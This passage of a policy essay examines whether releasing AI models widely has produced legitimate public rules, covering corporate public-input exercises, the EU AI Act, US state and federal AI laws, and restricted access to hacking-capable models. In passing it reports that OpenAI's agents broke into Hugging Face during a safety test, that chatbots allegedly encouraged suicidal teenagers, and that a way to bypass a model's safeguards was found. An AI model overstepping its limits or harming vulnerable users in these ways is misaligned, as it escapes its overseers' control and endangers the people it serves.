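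In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). The authors, who include several Claude models, thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) objects that the constitution does not mention the 2023 public-input exercise. He writes that after Anthropic's research arm had shown that public input works, "the company's product arm ignored the evidence." He adds that a 50% overlap also means a 50% divergence.

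Participants did not vote on Anthropic's full constitution, and the cut-off excluded some statements that most people liked, so the figure does not show that the public rejected half of the company's rules. "Ignored" is also slightly too strong if one public clause had already reached a released model. But Abiri's main objection would hold even if the two documents had matched exactly, because the decision to match them would still have been Anthropic's. Lawfare raised the same issue when it asked whether outsiders who examine the new constitution will have "meaningful authority" to amend it.

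### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The programme could produce better methods of consulting people, but the grants don't oblige OpenAI to use those methods, or to follow what people say if it does.

OpenAI then began gathering public input itself. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted to consider much broader public input. In August 2025 it reported the results of a larger effort in *Collective alignment*, which starts from the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

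OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on which it thought people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer, but OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

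OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having an AI model rank the same answers according to it. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so that training, rather than the Model Spec, may partly explain why its judgments matched people's. Participants could also like answers that fit the Model Spec without wanting OpenAI to be the one who writes it.

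OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the rankings and drafted amendments. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. After internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

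OpenAI also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially the fixed limits. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that restrict everyone, and those rules most need a source of authority beyond users' choices.

OpenAI had a reason for this caution, because participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who sees a single persuasive political message can't easily tell what would happen if a chatbot wrote a million of them. Participants also gave opinions on erotica without having to consider children's safety. But a panel with more time could hear from experts on both problems, so the weaknesses of a quick survey support a better public process as much as they support leaving the decision with the company.

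OpenAI listed legitimacy among the project's limitations. It wanted the work to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate, but worried that people would find a heavily automated process hard to interpret. That concern is mostly about perceived legitimacy. OpenAI could have rejected the results even if the survey had been perfectly clear.

### The exercises of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released about 15,000 criteria that participants in this survey had written for 986 prompts (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). They also released a shorter version that kept at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes criteria for a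 neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but leaves out the Islamic context.

Any summary leaves something out, and whoever summarises a disagreement influences the result. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full list, so outsiders can see what the short version omits.

Hitzig and colleagues also tested how well the criteria predict people's preferences. In a follow-up study, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the criteria are only a rough guide to what any individual wants. They predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of the comparisons.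 Hitzig and colleagues offered the data as a research tool and stressed that the criteria were the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from the same year, said the company was investing in mechanisms like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said when it issued the October version that it writes the document and sets the boundaries. Any public input that reached the October text therefore did so within limits that OpenAI set.

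The next month, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested a way to involve many more people by having AI agents deliberate about AI policy on their behalf. Such agents might be able to discuss confidential information that a company or government can't easily share with the public. The 746 people who tried the system preferred it to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using a single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

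Agents could move a policy towards what the person they represented wanted, but they had more influence when told to be wordier or less cooperative. A participant who knew how to write a pushy prompt could therefore have more influence than one who did not. A developer that used such a system to set its own rules might also supply the model that represented the public. Prabhu recommends using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

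### Where the exercises fall

Meta has also run Community Forums on AI with Stanford University. Meta intended the forums to be representative, but Ovadya and colleagues rate them L1 because they only inform the company's policies and products. Two of the paper's co-authors worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, so hostility to the company probably doesn't explain the low rating.

OpenAI's survey also belongs at L1, and all three exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. They also fit the second tier described by Mushkani and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's exercise as an example. OpenAI's grants rank lower unless the company uses one of the resulting methods to inform a decision.

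These exercises could have transferred authority only if a company had given up some control over the question or the answer. Anthropic gave participants the most freedom over the question by letting them write their own rules. But the organisers had already decided that the rules would be about a chatbot's behaviour, and they removed proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one for AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. A proposal to delay the model's release would also have been out of scope. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the possible answers in its survey, though participants could write their own criteria.

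Arnstein noted that surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but that most of them had answered without knowing what else was possible. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Similarly, people who choose between four chatbot answers cannot use that choice to show that they would rather have an independent regulator.

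People did not have to be customers to take part. Anthropic required only that participants had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, and OpenAI's participants varied in how much they used AI. This is an advantage over ratings and boycotts, because people affected by AI could take part even if they did not use it. It also means these exercises do not support the strong claim. If Anthropic had bound itself to the public constitution, the participants' claim to speak for other Americans would have come from how the organisers selected them, not from their access to Claude.

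Anthropic's screening modestly supports the weak claim. The organisers introduced it because a pilot that included people unfamiliar with generative AI had produced poor data, even after attempts to educate them. Some familiarity apparently helps people contribute. But reading the news was enough to qualify, so the screening is not evidence that people need to use a model themselves.

The filter may also have excluded people whom AI could affect before they knew much about it. The organisers assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. The other 42% had not, though many of them may have heard of ChatGPT by the time of the exercise.

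### Is this market research?

A sceptic could say that the companies were doing market research. A cereal maker also asks a varied panel about several recipes and uses whatever answers it finds helpful, without giving the panel any power over the cereal. Arnstein called consultation a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offer nothing more, because they can show that they involved people without changing who decides. Mushkani and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them decision-making power or following up on what they say.

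The comparison to a cereal panel is fair about who held power, but less fair about what participants did, especially in Anthropic's exercise. Members of a cereal panel say what they would like to eat, whereas Anthropic asked people what rules a chatbot should follow with everyone. Its scoring method was designed to find rules that both groups could accept, which would be an unusual way to look for the most profitable product. Anthropic's partners and OpenAI also published their data, so critics can check how the companies used it.

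OpenAI's survey was closer to market research. The company said it designed the study to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider effects on society. Those preferences are useful for deciding how a chatbot should answer, but they give little guidance on rules that protect other people.

### Practising before power

Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies and the public have to build "democratic muscle" before they can share power well, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. This is reasonable. Anthropic's organisers learned from their pilots that people often misunderstood the task when they weren't shown example statements, which would have been damaging to discover after promising to adopt the results. Developers and their partners have since learned how to recruit participants, summarise disagreements and turn public statements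 into training instructions.

They also argue that companies have reasons to go further. Sharing some decisions may harm a company less than forced reorganisation or a loss of public trust would, and it can settle disputes among its staff. They answer the objection that governments should simply regulate by saying that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and that some governments are not very democratic. In their view, companies could try out new democratic processes, and governments could adopt these once they had matured.

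The experience of American cities gives less reason for optimism. Arnstein found that only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the federal Model Cities programme had come to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had demanded it. She concluded that people who have power normally want to keep it, so others usually have to take it from them. Developers may be different, but Anthropic did not follow its 2023 exercise with a public process for its 2026 constitution, and OpenAI was still describing its survey as an early-stage experiment in 2025.

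A developer could show that its pilots were leading to a transfer of authority by making a small commitment in advance. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a binding process could be limited to a single subject or to two years. OpenAI could, for instance, let a representative panel draft one default that protects non-users, and promise to adopt the draft unless the company published reasons for a veto under a procedure announced beforehand. That would reach L2 and leave the rest of the Model Spec unaffected. The risk would be small, and the public could see whether the company kept its promise.

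Even a binding panel would get its power from the company that set it up, which was Lazar's objection to Facebook's Oversight Board. Landemore suggested that AI companies could run a worldwide consultation. A month later, Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The two proposals could be compatible if companies helped to reach participants but did not choose the questions. Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority, and suggests that citizens could help draft AI constitutions that regulators would then require developers to follow. An independent assembly could set its own agenda, but developers could still ignore its decisions unless a law or contract required them to comply.

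## Whether wide release has led to public rules

If the case for wide release is right, people will learn from using AI, and laws that bind developers will follow. ChatGPT has been public for four years, which is long enough to check whether this has happened.

Good evidence that wide release has led to public rules would be a law that legislators wrote or changed because of what released systems had done, as recorded in its drafts or debates. The law should also have survived opposition from developers, because companies are still deciding the rules if a legislature can pass only what they already accept. A law's date alone proves little, since nearly all AI laws are newer than ChatGPT.

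### General-purpose models in Europe's AI Act

In April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated systems according to their use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that this left a gap, because a general-purpose model can end up inside thousands of products and no single use reveals all its risks. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed this out in a public consultation in August 2021.

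The EU's national governments took up the problem in the Council of the EU, where they negotiate laws. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own rules. In May 2022 officials discussed a French draft that defined such systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), which quotes TIME. Microsoft and Google had argued similarly that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to use a model for something risky.

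OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council of the EU adopted its position on AI rules, which already covered general-purpose AI. According to *Council of EU* (2022), some duties for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose models built into them, but a later measure would settle how. The governments had been negotiating for months and are unlikely to have learned much from six days of public access to ChatGPT.

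The chatbot had much more influence on the European Parliament. Dragoş Tudorache, who helped lead the Act through Parliament, said ChatGPT had exposed a "blind spot" in EU policy, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe’s first AI rules* reported that he also said it had removed any remaining doubt that rules were needed. In April 2023 a few lawmakers agreed in 11 days on a new draft that included copyright protection as a central part, according to The Express Tribune. Parliament's official text, adopted in June, added duties for the companies that make the underlying models.

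These duties met opposition. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported from company and EU documents that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In autumn 2023, several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the treatment of general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial parts of the negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

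The final Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, though open-source models are largely exempt from this. Makers of the most capable models, open or closed, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

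Europe therefore supports the weak claim fairly well. Legislators strengthened the rules after a public release, said that the release had influenced them, and kept the main duties despite opposition. But they had known about the gap since 2021. Uuk writes that ChatGPT did not reveal the problem but "made it politically impossible to ignore". Uuk has a reason to say this, since the institute pressed for these rules, but the date of the Council's position supports the account. The release seems to have given politicians a reason to fix a flaw that specialists already largely understood.

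It also took a long time. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to start in August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's argument depends on institutions being able to respond to one system before the next arrives, but the company replaced its main model several times in that time.

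### Companion chatbots, from a lawsuit to a statute

Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, are more clearly connected to public use. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its product had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide.

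In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. New York passed a shorter law first, as part of its budget that May. The New York law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal intent and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person.

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 243, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. The lawsuit drew national attention in the last weeks of the legislative session, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October.

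The law requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

In this case, legislators responded directly to what people learned from a released product. Their rules address specific problems the families described, such as how a chatbot responded to a suicidal teenager. The evidence is still mostly allegations, since Character.AI settled Garcia's case before a trial could establish what caused her son's death. But a legislature does not need proof of causation to require a crisis procedure.

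SB 243 passed despite industry opposition, but in a weaker form. TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would burden general-purpose models unnecessarily. The final law dropped an early requirement for regular outside audits, and some children's groups withdrew their support because of late amendments. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. He feared that AB 1064 might amount to a complete ban for minors.

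By June 2026 OpenAI was supporting laws that would require age checks, parental controls, crisis response plans and independent audits for services that teenagers use. These requirements go further than SB 243 in some respects. Learning by release may therefore have changed OpenAI's position as well as the law, although lawsuits from bereaved parents also gave the company reason to change.

### California's and New York's frontier laws

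The most advanced AI models, called frontier models, pose dangers that ordinary users rarely see. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include help with making a biological weapon. Someone could use ChatGPT daily to write emails without learning anything about these risks.

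California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and asked experts to advise on evidence-based rules.

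The group's final report, in June 2025, relied on research, the history of industries such as tobacco, and tests that developers had run on their own models. For example, it cited OpenAI's finding that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. OpenAI published that finding when it released a model, but the evidence came from testers and did not depend on anyone else using the model.

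SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Its author, the state legislator Alex Bores, originally wanted to forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

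Public use may have contributed indirectly. Because of ChatGPT, state legislators could win attention by working on AI, and the reporting duties will produce information about models after their release. However, these laws support the weak claim less than the companion-chatbot laws do, because neither law depended on ordinary users learning about catastrophic risks. Both laws are also milder than the bills that preceded them, and OpenAI now backs them, which suggests that developers' opposition mattered.

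### Congress after 2023

OpenAI had wanted the federal government to make these rules, but by December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI safety. Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch. In 2026 he told Axios that he had expected a basic framework from Congress to follow (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

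He attributed the delay to the technology's speed, which made it hard for people to know what to regulate without slowing innovation, and to the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big. The first explanation raises a problem for iterative deployment, which is supposed to help institutions keep up. If AI is moving too fast for a legislature to decide, the legislature may learn more from more frequent releases but have less time to use what it learns.

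Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In July, a bipartisan group led by Republican Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

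The Trump administration used a voluntary framework to review some advanced models before their release. The framework could give officials access for up to 30 days, and OpenAI submitted its Astra model. Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so voters can't learn from it or judge whether officials applied it well.

### What the industry spent

A longer wait for federal rules also gave companies more time to influence them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November elections. Many of these groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Others do not have to name their donors.

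That figure measures donations, but super PACs had spent much less by the election. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their spending at $72.3 million as of 6 November. About $27.9 million came from groups that generally oppose tighter regulation, and $44.4 million from groups that favour it.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the first side, wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry groups aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. On the other side, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred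 the group from spending this money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the group's wider network.

Bores became the main test of this spending when he ran for Congress in New York City. The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against him. He lost in June. It is hard to say whether the money defeated him, because some of it supported him and voters had other reasons to choose between candidates. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

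A legislator elsewhere could still conclude that writing an AI law may attract millions of dollars of opposition. This matters for the weak claim even when a campaign fails, because representatives could hesitate to propose the rules the public wants, even if wide release might teach the public exactly which rules those are. Money from Anthropic's side reduces that danger for supporters of regulation, but it also means that voters hear much of the argument from two groups of donors connected with rival developers.

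### The White House Accord and the companies' standards body

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and set up board committees to consider the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

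The Accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. For now, a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no statutory penalty. The administration has since made one promise more definite. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

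The Accord, which Congress did not vote on, also approves regular meetings at which companies set safety standards. Austin compares this to a soft waiver of antitrust law, which companies had said kept them from cooperating on safety. Weeks earlier, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI development. Companies therefore have permission to coordinate on safety, but they can't be sure how much caution the administration would accept.

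The companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as an attempt to work with the government. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected publicly. Officials then told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved.

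OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would work on safety tests and incident reports, and would accredit auditors. The companies had not decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be covered at first.

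Legislators could later adopt these standards, just as building laws include codes written by engineers. Until that happens, the Accord and the standards body fail the test of surviving opposition, because they bind companies only to what the companies have accepted. Neither came mainly from ordinary use. One incident that made the standards body more urgent was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a safety test.

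### The November elections and three bills

Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, giving Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years in office. Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Groups that favoured regulation did better, but Gage warns that the effect of their spending is hard to separate from the national swing, because most of the candidates they opposed were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

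AI's role in the vote is disputed. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both could be true, because people who worried about AI may have voted for the party they would have chosen anyway.

Voters were much clearer on data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These were binding public decisions about AI, but voters did not need to have used a chatbot to make them. Campaign Legal Center cites a survey in which opponents of local data centres mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons. People can learn about noise and water use by living near a data centre.

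Hashim expected the result to make strong federal legislation much more likely. By early December there were three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. OpenAI and Leading the Future had wanted a federal law to override stronger state laws, but none of the proposals would do so.

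| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Developers must meet government safety standards and can be liable for unintended acts by their models |

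The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They note that the Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Amodei's November outline shares some of the Act's elements, including evaluators inside the laboratories.

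None of the three is law, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A bill that passes will still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If a strong law does pass in 2027, it will be much better evidence that society can decide after release than anything Congress has done so far, though it would come more than four years after ChatGPT was released.

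### Would the rules have come anyway?

Europe would probably have adopted some rules for general-purpose models even without ChatGPT, because specialists had already identified the problem and the Council had a text. But the duties might have been lighter or come later, since the Council had postponed the details and Parliament had been unsure whether to act. The companion-chatbot laws would have had little to regulate if companies had not released the products. Small groups of testers supplied most of the evidence for the frontier laws, but it is hard to know whether legislators would have paid attention to the testers without ChatGPT.

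Societies have sometimes made rules before most people could use a technology. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a pause and appointed a board of residents, most with no background in the science, to study the risks. The board questioned researchers on both sides for months, and in 1977 the council made the board's main recommendations law. The first medicine produced with this technique, human insulin, did not go on sale in the United States until 1982.

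The comparison is imperfect because the city had to regulate a few laboratories rather than software that people could use anywhere, and nobody could know how the technique would later be used. But the residents could judge what precautions the experiments required without splicing genes themselves. A similar panel could have studied frontier models while their release was restricted. It would have learned less about how lonely teenagers talk to chatbots, and the case that wide release taught legislators something is strongest on that subject.

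In February 2023, a year before Sewell Setzer died, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. This suggests that a regulator with the power to act could have learned from less harm than American legislators did. It is not an argument against all release, because the authority was responding to a product already on the market.

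Early mistakes may harm society less than later ones would, but these mistakes still harmed particular people. Raine died more than a year after Setzer, while California was still considering its bill. Much of what legislators learned also came from parents, who had not used the chatbots themselves and had to go to court to make their experience public. SB 243 lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it took effect in January 2026, too late to compensate the families whose cases helped pass it.

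## Who decides how much access there is

ChatGPT had no public users before its launch on 30 November 2022, so public use could not have given anyone a say in the decision to launch it. With every release, a developer decides who may use a model before those people can use it, so their later use can't be what gave the developer the right to decide. This counts against the strong claim even if using a service amounts to consent, because the consent comes after the decision.

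A defender might answer that only a company's first release has this problem, because users of its earlier models could approve later ones in advance. Hundreds of millions of people were already using OpenAI's models when it launched GPT-5, but OpenAI did not ask them to approve it. Even if it had, they would have been approving a system they had never tried and whose effects, according to OpenAI, nobody could reliably foresee.

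### Approval after the fact

People can approve an AI release after it happens, which lawyers call ratification. If an office manager orders 500 chairs without permission, the firm can adopt the order later, and the order then binds the firm as if the manager had had permission. But the firm has to know what the manager ordered and be free to send the chairs back.

Whoever later approves an AI release would similarly need the standing to speak for the people it affects, a fair idea of what the system has done, and the power to refuse. Someone who keeps using ChatGPT speaks only for themselves and may know nothing about its effects on others.

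A legislature can come much closer to making a legitimate decision about access. When the European Union let general-purpose models stay on the market and imposed duties on their makers, its lawmakers had seen ChatGPT in use for a year and could have chosen differently. But they could approve access only for Europe, and by then refusing it had become harder.

A developer could make later approval more meaningful by releasing a hosted model for a fixed period, after which access would lapse unless a public body renewed it. The European Union already authorises some medicines one year at a time while their makers collect more evidence. This would not make the developer's original decision legitimate at the time, but it would limit how long the decision stood without approval.

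### Anthropic's chosen users

If use conferred authority, a developer that chose its users would also choose who could authorise it, like a government that picked its own voters. Several developers chose their users in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

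According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running that system. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other people had models that could find them. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

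| 2026 | Who got access | Who decided | The US government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic | Discussed the model's hacking abilities with Anthropic |
| 2 June, Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Anthropic | Worked with Anthropic in the weeks before |
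| 12 June, Mythos 5 | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with a government order | Barred access by foreigners without a licence |
| 26 June, Mythos 5 | US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Anthropic and the Commerce Department | Exempted "trusted partners" from its order |

Anthropic's choices are easy to defend by their results. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals would have got it on the same day as the people who maintain hospital software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Most of those people will never use Mythos, so restricting access may have served them better than wide release.

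However, the number of partners was very small. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had offered them to about 200, or at best one in a thousand. The first group also included Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic. They were sensible choices, since much of the internet runs on their computers. But Anthropic had written the criteria and applied them itself, so a smaller cloud company could reasonably ask who had compared its claim with theirs.

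Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work. In October it instead expanded its own verification programme, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

By then the public could use a closely related model. Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their performance in dangerous areas, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. The safeguards are a reasonable way to let people write reports or analyse data without giving them a hacking tool. But they weaken the argument from learning, because someone who uses Fable every day gets little experience of the abilities that made Anthropic restrict Mythos.

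### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also wants to give selected defenders more access than it gives the public. In June it backed policies to expand "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence. Its reason resembles Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, defenders have a brief and possibly temporary advantage, and should use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same abilities.

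Someone still has to decide which banks, clinics or freelance researchers can be trusted with a model's full hacking abilities. The federal evaluations that OpenAI supports would not settle this, because they test models and don't determine who should have access. If OpenAI decides alone, it exercises on a small scale the control by a single laboratory that Altman has called unacceptable. This objection is weaker if the restriction is short and covers only dangerous abilities, and if OpenAI publishes its admission criteria and lets applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

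On 26 June another developer released new models first to a "small group of trusted partners", at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which does not name the developer, reports that the developer called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability.

### When the government restricts access

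The order of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that it applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not tell at short notice which users were foreigners, so it disabled both models for all customers. According to Mayer Brown, press reports traced the order to an American company that had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June.

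An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide that a model is too dangerous to export. But the department did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and may not have had the legal power to issue it. Mayer Brown points out that officials said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

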